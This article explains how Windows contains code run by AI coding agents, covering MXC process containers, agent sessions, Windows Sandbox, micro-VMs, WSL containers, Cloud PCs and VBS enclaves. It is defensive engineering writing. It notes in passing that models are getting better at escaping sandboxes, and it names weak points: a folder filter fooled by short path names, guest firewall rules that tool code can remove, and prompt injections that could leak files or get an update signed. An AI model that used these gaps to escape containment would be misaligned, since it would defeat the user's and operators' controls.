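The ACL method is the easiest to follow in detail because it relies on the kernel's existing access check. Suppose Dana's agent runs a Node.js script that edits the home page and then tries to change the production configuration.

1. The harness passes the policy and the command to MXC, which obtains a package SID for the container.
2. MXC adds an entry to the ACL of `C:\Work\website` that lets the package read, write, execute and delete. On `C:\Deploy\config` and `C:\Tools\node` it adds entries for reading and executing only.
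3. MXC creates the process in a suspended state and puts it in a job object, which carries the user-interface limits. Only then does it let the process run, so no tool code executes before the limits are in place.
4. The script asks to write to `index.html`. Dana's SID passes the first check, and the entry for the package passes the second. The kernel returns a handle, and the script saves the page.
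5. The script asks to write to the production configuration. Dana's SID passes again, because Dana owns the file and may change it. The package may only read it, so the second check fails and the kernel refuses the request.
6. The script reports an error, which the harness returns to the model. When the command ends, MXC removes its entries from the three folders.

Dana can edit the configuration throughout, because the entries for the package don't affect Dana's own programs. The same script also could not open Dana's letters or saved passwords, although Codex's default policy would normally let it.

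As with Codex, any password in a file the script is allowed to read, such as the production configuration, can still reach the model through the script's output. Dana could avoid this by giving the tool a copy of the configuration without the passwords.

MXC also controls other things the tool receives from the harness. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in environment variables. When MXC builds the AppContainer itself, it gives the process a fresh set of variables, so secrets in the harness's variables don't reach the tool. A harness that calls `CreateProcessInSandbox` directly has to supply a fresh set itself, because the function otherwise passes on the harness's variables. The function never passes on open handles, which avoids the risk that forgotten handles pose in Chromium's design.

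### Network rules and proxies

An AppContainer without a network capability cannot connect to the internet. Windows enforces this outside the tool's process, so hostile code cannot bypass it by ignoring a setting or bringing its own networking library. In the code Holmwood examined, MXC adds the `internetClient` capability only if the policy allows network access.

For finer control, that code can create Windows Firewall rules that allow or block particular hosts. It attaches each rule to the container's package SID, so the rule affects the tool and the processes it starts but not Dana's browser. Unlike Codex, MXC therefore doesn't need a separate account for network control, although adding the rules still generally requires administrator rights.

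Developers could not assume that this code worked, because Microsoft's introduction to the June source code listed blocking outbound traffic and filtering by host as not yet supported on Windows. A developer who set `"allowOutbound": false` in that version had good reason to test it with a program that tried to connect.

MXC can also route all outbound traffic from a tool's container through a chosen proxy, using a setting described in the `CreateProcessInSandbox` reference. The proxy can apply rules that are hard to express in a firewall, such as allowing downloads from a package registry but not uploads.

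A program may be able to ignore a proxy setting, as it could in OpenAI's first prototype. The personal reference page *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* describes MXC's proxying on Linux and macOS as cooperative for this reason. On Windows, a developer should rely on the proxy to restrict network access only after confirming that the container cannot connect by any other route. A simple test is to run a program in the container that ignores proxy settings and tries to reach an outside server.

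Even a well-enforced network rule doesn't limit what the tool can do on the servers it reaches. If Dana gives the tool a key to a GitHub account and allows connections to GitHub, the tool can delete anything the key allows it to. CodeReport Global advises keeping production credentials out of the sandbox and limiting remote accounts separately.

### The screen, the clipboard and other programs

A tool that cannot open Dana's files might still reach them through programs that can. It could read a password from the clipboard or send keystrokes to the window of a program that runs with Dana's full rights. MXC uses two mechanisms to guard against this.

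One blocks the process from calling `win32k.sys`, the graphics part of the kernel, which Chromium also blocks its renderers from calling. Windows applies the block before any of the tool's code runs. Microsoft recommends the block for work that needs no windows, such as a background script. Command-line programs that load the Windows interface libraries may fail to start, even if they never open a window.

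The other is the job object, which Chromium also uses. MXC can set separate limits on reading the clipboard, writing to it, using windows belonging to programs outside the job, changing the display, switching desktops and shutting down the PC. A test program in the source code tries these operations inside a container and confirms that they fail.

Two of the job limits, on changing the input method and on injecting artificial input, exist only in newer versions of Windows. On older versions, MXC leaves them out so that the kernel will accept the rest. The tool then runs with fewer limits than the policy specifies, so a developer who depends on blocking artificial input should test that it is blocked on the oldest version in use.

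The table compares these limits as of June. The defaults are the Windows function's, so a harness that uses MXC may start from stricter ones.

| Limit | What enforces it | Can tool code ignore it? | If the caller requests nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to files | BFS or the kernel's ACL check | No | No access to the user's files once AppContainer is on |
| Internet access | AppContainer network isolation | No | No access once AppContainer is on |
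| Proxy | Proxy settings for the container | Possibly, if another route is open | No proxy |
| Calls to the graphics system | The kernel | No | Calls allowed |
| Clipboard, display and other interface limits | The job object | No | No interface limits |

A "No" in the table assumes that the tool cannot escape through a kernel bug. Microsoft acknowledged in its June announcement that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes and gave this as a reason for adding small virtual machines to MXC.

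### From the June preview to version 1.0

When Microsoft released the MXC preview on 2 June 2026, it warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that MXC sometimes generated policies that allowed too much. The warning was still there in a later preview version, by which time Microsoft had declared the macOS sandbox stable. Crabbox, a tool that can run commands through MXC, repeated the warning to its users in *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*.

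The preview also lacked denied paths on Windows, so a policy could not allow access to a folder but block part of it. This affects almost every coding agent, even though AppContainer denies access by default. Write access to Dana's repository includes its `.git` folder, which Codex protects with a deny entry. With the preview, Dana would have had to grant access to the repository's other folders individually, leaving out `.git`.

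Version 1.0 became generally available on 7 October 2026, with development kits for Rust, .NET and Node.js. Microsoft supports process containers on Windows 11 version 24H2 (build 26100) or later. In the announcement, Microsoft says that MXC is "designed to prevent" an agent from changing the server configuration in the website example, whatever the model, a plug-in or a tool tries to do. This claim is much stronger than the one Microsoft made in June.

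It is less clear which MXC failures Microsoft would fix. Microsoft's servicing criteria cover AppContainer but do not mention MXC, and their latest revision is two years older than MXC 1.0. If MXC's launcher mistranslated a policy and allowed access to an extra folder, AppContainer would still have enforced what the launcher requested, so Microsoft might not treat the mistake as a breach of the AppContainer boundary.

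Not every sandbox that MXC can start is generally available. In June the process container was the only one on Windows that did not need an experimental setting. CodeReport Global's summary of Microsoft's overview at the October release lists process containers for Windows 11, macOS and Linux, and still classes the small virtual machines as experimental. CodeReport Global also recommends testing the exact combination of Windows version and sandbox before deployment, because the development kit's platform-support check doesn't test every limit.

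### Which agents use it

When Microsoft announced the preview, GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, was already using process containers to restrict what the code its model generates and runs can do. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can stay active in the background, was also running its main Windows components through MXC by then. Nvidia built the Windows version of OpenShell, its package for running such agents, on MXC, and Hermes Agent's developers planned to use both MXC and OpenShell.

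OpenAI was more tentative. In June, Wiesen said only that working with Microsoft on MXC let OpenAI "explore new patterns" for running generated code safely. Codex's own sandbox remained the default even after Codex gained an MXC option. This is understandable, because MXC makes AppContainers easier to set up but doesn't remove OpenAI's original objection to them.

Copilot CLI's adoption of MXC shows that a coding agent can run at least some of its commands within these limits, but it provides little evidence about whether MXC can withstand a determined attacker.

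### What MXC costs to run and to write

Microsoft describes process isolation as fast and lightweight, but its announcement gives no start-up times. A process container should start much faster than a full virtual machine because it doesn't have to start a second operating system. Its overhead compared with an ordinary process depends mainly on how MXC enforces the file rules.

In the June version, MXC set up a process container for each command and took it down afterwards. With BFS, MXC handles file access by registering and clearing a few rules. ACL changes can be as slow as they are for Codex, since a JavaScript project can contain tens of thousands of files. MXC also has to reverse these changes when the command ends. Codex makes most of its ACL changes once, during setup, but MXC could repeat its changes hundreds of times in a working day.

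A harness can reduce this overhead by running several related commands in one container, for example with a script that installs packages, builds the site and tests it. The commands then share one set of permissions, so the policy has to allow everything that any of them needs. Before choosing MXC for a large repository, a developer should time an empty command in a container on a typical PC and check which method MXC used for the files.

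The first policy is easy to write, since the website example needs only a few lines, but finding out what belongs in it takes longer. The June development kit included one helper that collected the folders of installed tools and another that added a place for temporary files. These save time, but Microsoft warns against overly generous policies, so the resulting policy should be read before it is used. A folder of installed tools may also contain configuration files that hold passwords.

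Policies are hard to test because a tool may need a particular folder only occasionally, such as when it downloads a package for the first time. MXC has an audit mode for diagnosing problems, `wxc-exec --audit`, but it switches off the sandbox's protection. Dana could use it with a trusted build script but should never use it with code that a model has just written or a server that a stranger supplied.

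If MXC is missing or the PC doesn't support a limit that the policy requires, the harness should refuse to run the command. Running it without a sandbox would keep the agent working, but it would give the tool all of Dana's rights without Dana's knowledge.

A process inside an AppContainer cannot call `CreateProcessInSandbox`, because Microsoft has not settled how nested sandboxes should work. If Dana puts the agent harness itself in a process container, the harness cannot use that function to give each tool its own narrower container. One workaround is a small broker, like Chromium's, that runs outside the container and starts tools at the harness's request.

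A company also has to distribute the policies and keep them up to date. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes how Microsoft is adding these policies to Intune, its service for managing company PCs.

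## Separate sessions, Windows Sandbox and micro-VMs

A process container keeps the tool in Dana's own logon session, which works well for short commands that need a known set of files. Microsoft considers it too limiting for work that spreads over many long-running processes, or for an agent that needs its own desktop to operate ordinary applications. A tool like that can have its own Windows account and session, or, if its code may be hostile, its own virtual machine with a separate kernel. Either way, Dana has to share the files the tool needs, and sharing them carelessly can undo much of the protection.

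### A separate account and session

A session holds the processes, windows and desktops that belong to one logon. If two people stay logged on to a family PC, each has a session, and programs in one cannot see or control the windows in the other. An agent session separates the agent from Dana in the same way. It has its own desktop, clipboard and input, so tool code cannot read a password Dana has just copied or type into Dana's open terminal. A process container needs separate limits for the desktop, clipboard and input.

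Running the agent under a separate account protects Dana's files. The agent's token has a different SID from Dana's, so by default, as Holmwood explains, the kernel denies the agent access to Dana's profile folder and personal registry settings. The agent also cannot decrypt secrets that Windows encrypts for Dana's account. Windows attributes everything the agent does to the agent's account, which makes it easier to work out who changed a file.

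Microsoft has been testing this arrangement as the "agent workspace". According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off by default, and when an administrator turns it on, it applies to everyone who uses the PC. Each agent then has its own account and permissions. Early versions gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds ask for consent, and the user can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it.

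That choice covers all six folders together. If Dana's repository were in Documents, sharing it would also share the tax returns next to it.

An agent account can also open, without a permission prompt, any folder that all authenticated users can open. Windows usually gives a new folder at the top of the C: drive an ACL entry that lets authenticated users change its contents. In the website example, the agent might be able to overwrite the production configuration in `C:\Deploy\config` even though Dana never shared it. Dana should check that folder's ACL and remove the entry before relying on a separate account.

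### MCP servers in an agent session

Agents can find and call installed MCP servers through a Windows list called the on-device agent registry. In the preview, these servers run in an agent session by default. Microsoft says a proxy built into the registry handles consent and keeps an audit log. A server in an agent session has the agent account's token, so the kernel denies it access to Dana's files even if it bypasses the proxy.

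The server cannot reach Dana's files, settings, credentials or open windows unless Dana grants file access. It can still use the internet, run programs in its own session, and read and write the agent account's own files. Containment therefore does little to stop a malicious server from leaking whatever Dana or the model gives it.

Windows grants file consent to the host application, so the consent covers all the servers that application uses. Suppose Dana's host uses one server to search documents and another, from an unknown developer, to look up the weather. If Dana lets the search server read the user files, the weather server can read them too, and it can also reach the internet. Dana could avoid this by using the two servers from different host applications.

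To run contained, a server must be an `.exe` program with a Windows package identity, registered through MSIX, Microsoft's format for app packages. Its developer must also write a manifest that describes the server and lists its tools. This is modest work for a company that already ships Windows apps, but many MCP servers are Python or JavaScript scripts. Servers in MCP bundles, a simpler package format with the extension `.mcpb`, cannot run contained. For testing, the user can turn on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting that lets servers run with more access. Hastily written servers are more likely to come as scripts or bundles than as Windows packages, so containment may miss some of the riskiest ones.

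### Sharing folders into a session

MXC can create an agent session for a harness's own tools. In the experimental June code that Holmwood examined, a session goes through these stages:

1. MXC registers the harness with Windows, which creates a new account for the agent and chooses its name.
2. MXC passes Windows the folders listed in the policy, and Windows grants the new account access to them.
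3. Windows starts the session. MXC runs a command there and relays its input and output to the harness.
4. The harness can run more commands in the same session. A test server can stay running between them, whereas MXC set up and took down a process container for each command.
5. MXC stops the session and deletes the account.

The folder list needs care because permissions are inherited. When Windows shares a folder with the agent, it adds an ACL entry for the agent's SID, and the files and folders below inherit that entry. This suits `C:\Work\website`, where the tool needs the whole tree. But if Dana shared `C:\Users` to give the agent one file in a profile, the entry could also apply to every user's documents, downloads and program settings. Sharing `C:\` could give the agent access to most of the disk.

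MXC's developers called this "catastrophic" in a comment and added an emergency filter that drops requests to share a drive root, the Windows folder, `C:\Users`, the Program Files folders or `ProgramData`. The filter compares text, so it misses some alternative spellings of a path, such as the short name `PROGRA~1`, and links that lead to a protected folder. It should catch a developer's mistake, but because of these gaps a harness shouldn't let the model or a tool choose which folders to share. The filter also drops requests silently, so the developer may learn of the problem only when the tool can't find a file.

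Holmwood could not tell from the code how many rights the agent account had, because Microsoft had not yet released the Windows component that creates the account. A developer should test what the account can read before sharing anything with it.

### The shared kernel

Tool code in an agent session, an AppContainer or the Codex sandbox calls the same Windows kernel as Dana's own programs. That kernel checks the ACLs, keeps accounts apart and enforces the job limits. If the code exploits a serious flaw in any kernel function it can call, it may gain control of the kernel and escape all these restrictions.

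Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported that month in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws were in the kernel, how many a sandboxed process could have reached, or how many would have let it escape. Microsoft credits language models for the volume, so the rise may reflect better searching more than worse code. The rise also suggests that earlier searches had missed many flaws in Microsoft's software. Language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes too.

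A virtual machine reduces this risk by giving tool code a separate kernel. When the code opens a file, the call goes to the guest's kernel, which has no access to Dana's disk unless the host provides it. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the guest. To reach Dana's files, the attacker needs another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the host software that provides the guest's network, graphics and shared folders.

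This second barrier has flaws too, and some of October's fixes may have been for it. The hypervisor still helps because hostile code has to get through two barriers, and the second exposes far fewer functions than the Windows kernel. Each extra connection to the host reduces that advantage. Antivirus software on the host can also monitor less of what the tool does inside the guest.

### How Windows Sandbox shares the PC

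Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine with a full Windows desktop. Windows deletes the virtual machine when the user closes it. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox* lists it for the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions. Home users cannot install it, which is one reason OpenAI rejected it for Codex.

A traditional virtual machine needs its own copy of an operating system, which can take up many gigabytes. Microsoft's *Windows Sandbox architecture* explains that Windows Sandbox builds most of its copy from the Windows system files already on the PC. Most of these files never change during normal use, so the sandbox can share them with the host. Windows keeps clean copies of the few that do change, so the sandbox starts without the host's changes to them. The resulting image takes up about 500 MB.

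The host and guest also share memory. When a program in the sandbox loads `ntdll.dll`, a library nearly every Windows program uses, it uses the same physical memory pages as programs on the host. The shared pages contain Windows program code, not Dana's data. If the host runs short of memory, it can take some back from the sandbox, much as it would from an ordinary process.

*Windows Sandbox* (Pulapaka, 2018), the post that introduced the feature, describes how the host also controls the sandbox's processor time. The hypervisor normally schedules virtual machines, but for Windows Sandbox the host schedules the guest's virtual processors like the threads of a process, so Dana's editor can interrupt a long build inside the sandbox. Microsoft's current architecture page omits this scheduler, so newer versions may work differently. The post also describes how Windows avoids a full boot each time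 by saving the memory and processor state of a started sandbox to disk and restoring it for the next one.

### Folders and networks that weaken the sandbox

A developer configures the sandbox with a short XML file whose name ends in `.wsb`. For the website example, it might look like this:

```xml
<Configuration>
  <Networking>Disable</Networking>
  <ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>
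  <AudioInput>Disable</AudioInput>
  <vGPU>Disable</vGPU>
  <MappedFolders>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Work\website</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\website</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>false</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
    <MappedFolder>
      <HostFolder>C:\Deploy\config</HostFolder>
      <SandboxFolder>C:\config</SandboxFolder>
      <ReadOnly>true</ReadOnly>
    </MappedFolder>
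  </MappedFolders>
</Configuration>
```

The first four settings matter because Microsoft chose the defaults for people trying out an unfamiliar program. According to Microsoft's *Use and configure Windows Sandbox*, the sandbox by default has network access, shares the clipboard and microphone with the host, and uses a virtual graphics processor, which can expose more of the host to attack. An agent's build needs none of these except perhaps the network.

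With networking on, the sandbox can reach the internet and possibly other machines on the internal network. Even if the hypervisor works as designed, a prompt injection could then make the tool send the production configuration to an attacker, or attack a company server that outsiders can't contact directly.

Mapped folders are writable unless the configuration file makes them read-only, and changes to them remain after Windows deletes the sandbox. The configuration above gives the tool the whole repository, including its `.git` folder. Hostile code could leave a Git hook there, which Codex's deny entry is meant to prevent, or change a build script. Either could later run on the host with Dana's full rights, without exploiting a hypervisor flaw. To prevent this, Dana could map the whole repository read-only, give the tool a separate folder for its output, and inspect the output before using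 it.

Limits also need to be set from outside the guest because commands started from the configuration file normally run as an administrator there. MXC's June code was less safe because it relied on the guest's own firewall to restrict networking. It turned on the sandbox's network so the host could communicate with a helper program in the guest, and the helper then set the firewall to block every other connection. Tool code running in the guest with administrator rights could remove those rules.

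### Windows Sandbox and developer tools

Programs installed on the host aren't available in Windows Sandbox, so Dana would have to install Node.js and Git there or map their folders. Check Point Research's *Playing in the Windows Sandbox*, a 2021 study of the sandbox's internals, found that users could not prepare a base image with tools already installed. A start-up script can install them, but it must run each time a new sandbox opens.

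Only one sandbox can run at a time, so two agents cannot each have their own. A harness could keep one open and send it many commands, as MXC's June code did. That saves time, but changes made by one command remain when the next one starts. If a malicious package installs itself during the website task, it may still be there when the agent starts on another project. The harness should therefore close the sandbox between tasks, or at least before it gives the tools a different set of files.

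### Hyperlight and NanVix

A model's ten-line Python script doesn't need a Windows desktop. A micro-VM leaves out the desktop and most of the operating system, so it has less to load and can start faster. MXC's source code supports two micro-VMs on Windows, Hyperlight and NanVix.

Hyperlight runs Python on a unikernel, a very small system image built for a single program. MXC starts Python once, saves a snapshot of the guest's memory, and restores that snapshot before each later script. A script therefore cannot leave altered variables or a modified library in memory for the next one, but it can still leave files in any writable folder the harness shares with the guest.

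The host-side part of Hyperlight runs inside MXC's launcher process, so MXC doesn't have to start another program for each script. However, if hostile code escaped through a flaw in that part, it would run in a process that normally has Dana's rights.

NanVix starts a small guest operating system through a separate host program. On Windows the guest starts from a saved memory snapshot, while on Linux it has to boot each time.

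Neither can replace Dana's PC. In MXC, Hyperlight runs only Python, so it suits scripts that analyse data or convert documents but cannot run Git or the website's Node.js build. Dana would have to find or write tools that work in the guest. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported after the October release that separate virtual machines were still only a future option for MXC.

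### Linux containers on Windows

The website's build would probably run well on Linux, so WSL containers are more practical for Dana. WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs a Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine. A container packages a program with the Linux libraries it needs and runs on that kernel. Microsoft made WSL containers available to all Windows 11 users at the end of September 2026 (*WSL containers is now generally available on Windows 11*).

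Dana can start a container with the command `wslc run` and the name of an image, a ready-made set of files that might contain Node.js and Git. A Windows harness can also start containers through a programming interface. Unlike Windows Sandbox, containers let Dana prepare the tools once and reuse them. Someone has to maintain the image, because its copy of Node.js keeps any security flaws until someone rebuilds the image.

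The hypervisor separates the container from the Windows kernel. Containers in the same virtual machine still share a Linux kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let one tool reach another. If Dana uses one container for a trusted build and another for a stranger's MCP server, the two containers should be in different virtual machines.

MXC's June code could run a container with no network interface, which is a strong limit. To allow only certain hosts, MXC added firewall rules inside the container and gave the container the privilege to change them. Hostile tool code might use that privilege to remove the rules. For a tool that needs only one package registry, it would be safer to download the packages first and run the build with no network.

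### Live folders and copied files

A tool in a virtual machine usually has to change some of the user's files. One way to share them is a live mount, which lets the guest work directly on the host's folder. Windows Sandbox, Hyperlight and WSL containers all use live mounts, and each can make a folder read-only. Borisov reports in *WSL Gets Its Own Linux Container Runtime with Docker-Like Commands* that Microsoft chose virtiofs for WSL containers. This file system is designed for sharing between a host and its guests, and it should make access to Windows files faster.

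NanVix copies the files instead. For an edit to the website's home page, it works like this:

1. MXC copies the files that the policy allows into a temporary folder on the host.
2. It gives that folder to the guest and changes the paths in the script to match.
3. The script edits the copy of `index.html`. Dana's original stays as it was.
4. If the script exits normally, MXC copies the writable files back. If it crashes or runs out of time, MXC skips this step and Dana keeps the original.

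MXC treats an exit with an error code as normal, so it may copy back the half-finished results of a failed build. It also copies the files back without review, so a malicious script only has to finish normally to get its changes onto Dana's disk.

| | Live mount | Copy in and out |
|---|---|---|
| When changes reach Dana's files | Immediately | When the script ends |
| If the tool crashes halfway | Partial changes remain | The originals are unchanged |
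| If Dana edits a file at the same time | The tool sees the edit | The copy back may overwrite it |
| With a very large repository | No copying | Copying may take longer than the script |
| Chance to review changes first | None, unless the folder is read-only | Yes, if the harness adds a review |

A harness can add the review that MXC leaves out. It could give the tool a copy of the repository without its `.git` folder, compare the result with the original, show Dana the differences, and apply only the ones Dana accepts. Dana would be much more likely to spot a harmful change in a small edit than among thousands of generated files, so for a website build, the harness could discard the generated files and keep only changes to the source code.

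### Start-up time, memory and disk

There are few published measurements for these mechanisms, and those that exist rarely say what hardware was involved.

| Mechanism | Start-up time | Memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent session | Microsoft gives no time but calls it more efficient than Windows Sandbox for common operations (2025) | Varies with activity | No figure |
| Windows Sandbox | "A few seconds", according to Microsoft, with no hardware stated | At most 4 GB by default; at least 2 GB to start, according to Microsoft | About 500 MB now, according to Microsoft; about 100 MB in December 2018, according to Pulapaka |
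| Hyperlight | Holmwood gives none (June 2026) | No figure | No figure |
| NanVix | Holmwood gives none (June 2026) | No figure | No figure; also needs room for the copied files |
| WSL containers | Holmwood gives none (June 2026) | No figure | No figure; depends partly on the image |

If a sandbox took five seconds to start and the agent ran 300 commands, starting a new sandbox for each command would add 25 minutes. One sandbox for the whole task would add only five seconds, so a slow start encourages developers to reuse it and accept whatever earlier commands left behind. Hyperlight avoids this tradeoff if it can restore its snapshot quickly enough. MXC reports restore time separately from script time, so developers can easily measure it on an ordinary PC.

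In 2018, Pulapaka listed 4 GB of memory, 1 GB of free disk space and two processor cores as the minimum for Windows Sandbox, and recommended 8 GB of memory and four cores. Those figures don't include the resources needed to run a modern code editor, a browser and an agent alongside it.

### A PC in the cloud

The tool can also run on a different computer. Windows 365 for Agents, which became generally available in June 2026, gives an agent a Cloud PC, a Windows virtual machine in Microsoft's data centres. According to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), each Cloud PC runs in Microsoft's Azure subscription and the customer manages it through Intune. If hostile code takes over the Cloud PC, it still has no direct route to Dana's files, and the company can discard the machine.

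Dana's local repository isn't on the Cloud PC either, so the agent would normally fetch the code from a server and send its changes back for review. That suits a company whose code and applications are already online, but it's a lot of setup for editing one page on a laptop. The Cloud PC also needs accounts and passwords for the services it uses, and an injected instruction can make the agent misuse those wherever it runs.

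Microsoft is now adding features that make the Cloud PC more useful but less isolated. *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announces a preview that lets agents reach applications on a customer's internal network, and a private preview of persistent Cloud PCs for long-running work. An attacker who compromises a persistent Cloud PC may keep access from one task to the next and, if that PC can reach the internal network, could also attack the customer's other systems.

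## VBS enclaves and secrets the host must not read

Suppose Dana's website also offers a desktop program for download. The program checks a digital signature on each update before installing it, so that only Dana can publish a new version. The agent builds the updates and has to get them signed. If malware copied the private signing key, the malware's author could sign harmful updates on any computer, and Dana's users would install them.

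A VBS enclave protects the trusted code inside it from a possibly hostile process and kernel outside, the reverse of a sandbox. The enclave is a DLL (a library of code that a program loads) that runs in VTL1 but occupies part of the address space of an ordinary process, called its host. In this example, the harness is the host, and the enclave holds the signing key.

Only a VBS enclave, the secure kernel and the hypervisor can see the enclave's code and data (Pulapaka, 2024, *Securely design your applications and protect your sensitive data with VBS enclaves*). The hypervisor enforces this with memory tables that the normal kernel cannot change. It also restricts hardware devices' direct access to memory, so an attacker can't use a device to get around the restriction.

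A VBS enclave's memory is protected from its host, but by default the enclave can read and write the host's memory. This access makes it convenient to exchange data, but it also causes the most common mistakes in writing enclaves.

### From a DLL to a running enclave

Microsoft's *Development guide for Virtualization-based security (VBS) Enclaves* builds a sample enclave that does nothing more than combine a number with a fixed value. A signing enclave would go through the same stages:

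1. The developer writes a DLL with a few functions that the host may call. A record in the DLL sets the enclave's identity numbers, version, memory size and number of threads.
2. The developer compiles the DLL with special versions of the standard libraries and signs it. The certificate has to permit enclave use and identify the author.
3. The host calls `CreateEnclave`, which sets aside a region of the host's address space.
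4. The host loads the DLL into that region and calls `InitializeEnclave`. The secure kernel verifies the signature and the code. From then on, the host cannot modify the enclave.
5. The host calls one of the enclave's functions through `CallEnclave`. The processor switches to VTL1, and Windows clears the processor's registers except those that carry the argument and the result.
6. The enclave can call a function in the host in the same way. For example, it may ask the host to reserve memory for a result whose size the host could not predict.
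7. When the work is finished, the host calls `DeleteEnclave`.

Anything that exists only in the enclave's memory is then gone. To keep the signing key for the next release, the enclave encrypts it with `EnclaveSealData`, a function that only VBS enclaves can call. The host saves the encrypted key as an ordinary file and later passes it back for the enclave to decrypt.

When the enclave seals the key, it also sets a policy for which enclaves can unseal it. The strictest policy accepts only identical code, so Dana could not update the enclave without losing access to the key. The loosest accepts any enclave by the same author, so a flaw in one of the author's other enclaves could expose the key.

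An enclave can also produce an attestation report, signed evidence of what code it is running. According to Pulapaka, the report covers the state of the PC, the enclave and its DLLs, and whether the enclave is in debug mode. A company server can check the report before sending the enclave a secret. If the report includes a public key that the enclave generated, the server can encrypt the secret so that only the enclave can read it. The report doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or that the host is trustworthy.

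### Signing a release

The enclave should generate the signing key itself. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Watson, 2025), Microsoft's guidance on making enclaves safer, points out that any process can load an enclave and the enclave cannot tell which one did. If Dana's harness generated the key and passed it in, malware could run the setup first and supply a key the attacker already knew. If the enclave generates the key, an attacker who runs the setup first does not learn it. The enclave gives out only the public key, which Dana builds into the desktop program.

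For each release, the harness then makes one call to the enclave, passing it the update and the sealed key. The enclave copies both into its own memory, unseals the key and computes the update's hash, a short value that changes if the file does. It signs the hash, copies the signature out and erases the unsealed key. The harness attaches the signature to the update.

The table shows what happens if malware takes control of the harness or the normal kernel, assuming the enclave has no bugs and uses a strict sealing policy.

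| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the key from the harness's memory, even as an administrator | Fails, because the key is in VTL1 memory |
| Copy the file that contains the sealed key | Yields only encrypted data |
| Change the enclave's code so that it reveals the key | Fails, because the signature no longer matches |
| Ask the enclave to sign a harmful update | Succeeds |
| Swap the update just before the harness passes it in | Succeeds |
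| Load the enclave from another program and pass it the sealed key | Succeeds, and the enclave signs whatever that program supplies |
| Delete the sealed key or refuse to call the enclave | Succeeds, and Dana cannot publish an update |

text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024) compares this to hiring a doorkeeper who wears the only key to an apartment around his neck. Nobody can steal or copy the key, but the doorkeeper opens the door for anyone who asks. The attacker in the example doesn't need the key either, because a valid signature on a harmful update is enough. A prompt injection could have the same effect without any malware, if it persuaded the model to request a signature on the wrong file.

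Keeping the key in the enclave still helps because the attacker has to sign updates on Dana's PC, where security software might detect the attack, and loses access to the key once the malware is removed. With a stolen key, the attacker could sign updates for years on a computer that Dana never sees. Harmful updates the enclave has already signed would still pass the desktop program's check, so Dana would have to find and block them.

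### What a trustworthy approval needs

If Dana had the harness ask for confirmation before each signature, a compromised harness would skip the question. Giving the harness a password for the enclave wouldn't help either, because malware could read the password from the harness's memory.

The enclave could try to inspect its host and reject requests if the host has been altered. text/plain describes this as extremely difficult. The enclave would have to compare all of the host's code with a known good copy, and an attacker could change the code just after the comparison. Accessibility programs and security tools also add code to other processes, so the check would often reject an uncompromised harness. The enclave also cannot ask Dana directly, because it cannot display a window.

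Windows Hello, which verifies a user by face, fingerprint or PIN, offers a partial answer. Nair's *Microsoft Enhances Security with User-Bound Encryption and VBS Enclaves* describes how Microsoft's enclave development kit can tie a key to a Windows Hello authorisation. Malware then couldn't use the key while Dana slept. But the authorisation shows only that Dana was present. If the harness displayed the name of the genuine update but sent the enclave a different file, Dana would approve the wrong file.

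A trustworthy approval would have to identify the exact file and come from a device the host doesn't control, such as a company release server. The enclave would compute the update's hash from its own copy and generate a random number for the request. The harness would pass both to the server. If the server approved the update, it would sign the hash and the number together, and the enclave would verify the signature with a public key built into its code. The harness could block these messages but not change them unnoticed, and the random number would stop it from reusing an old approval.

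The server also needs to check the update before approving its hash. It could build the update itself from source code that a second developer had reviewed and compare the results. If it approved every hash it received, the attacker could get a hash approved by sending one more request.

Dana would also need a new signing key when adding this check to an existing enclave. The old version would still have a valid signature, and if the sealing policy let it unseal the sealed key, an attacker could load the old version to avoid the check.

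A company that sets up such a server may do better to keep the signing key there and have the server sign approved updates. The enclave is more useful if the final signature has to be made on the PC.

### SQL Server and Recall

Microsoft's database program SQL Server avoids the problem of an untrustworthy caller by keeping useful data from the database engine, which hosts the enclave. Its Always Encrypted feature keeps sensitive columns encrypted so that the database's administrators cannot read them. The engine itself can do little with those columns except test whether two values are equal. Pulapaka explains that the engine passes more complex operations to the enclave, which decrypts the data and computes the answer.

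The database client runs outside the engine and sets up an encrypted channel to the enclave. The client can check the attestation report before it gives the enclave a key. The engine carries the messages but has no access to the decrypted data. This works well because the client is trusted and runs outside the untrusted host, like the release server in Dana's case.

Recall has a harder task because it must show its secrets to a user at the same PC. It regularly saves snapshots of the screen so that the user can search for something seen earlier. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Recall encrypts the snapshots and that only its enclave can use the keys. The user must authenticate with Windows Hello, and the authorisation times out. Recall also limits the rate of requests and uses counters that malware cannot wind back, so a malicious program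 can't easily copy the whole history in one session.

Recall's search window runs outside the enclave, so the enclave has to send it decrypted snapshots. In March 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah reported a tool that collects this data from the process that displays it. According to Windows Central, the tool waits for the user to authenticate, or prompts them to, and then reads what the enclave releases. Hagenah called the enclave "rock solid" but complained that the data is poorly protected outside it.

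Microsoft did not accept that this was a vulnerability, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agreed. Microsoft's position is consistent with its servicing criteria, since Windows normally lets one of the user's programs read another's memory, but it does not help someone whose screen history has leaked. A signing enclave is less exposed to this problem because it releases only the signature, which is meant to be public.

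### Why tool code does not belong inside

An enclave's strong boundary does not restrict the host process, which keeps Dana's token, so a developer cannot rely on an enclave to contain a stranger's MCP server.

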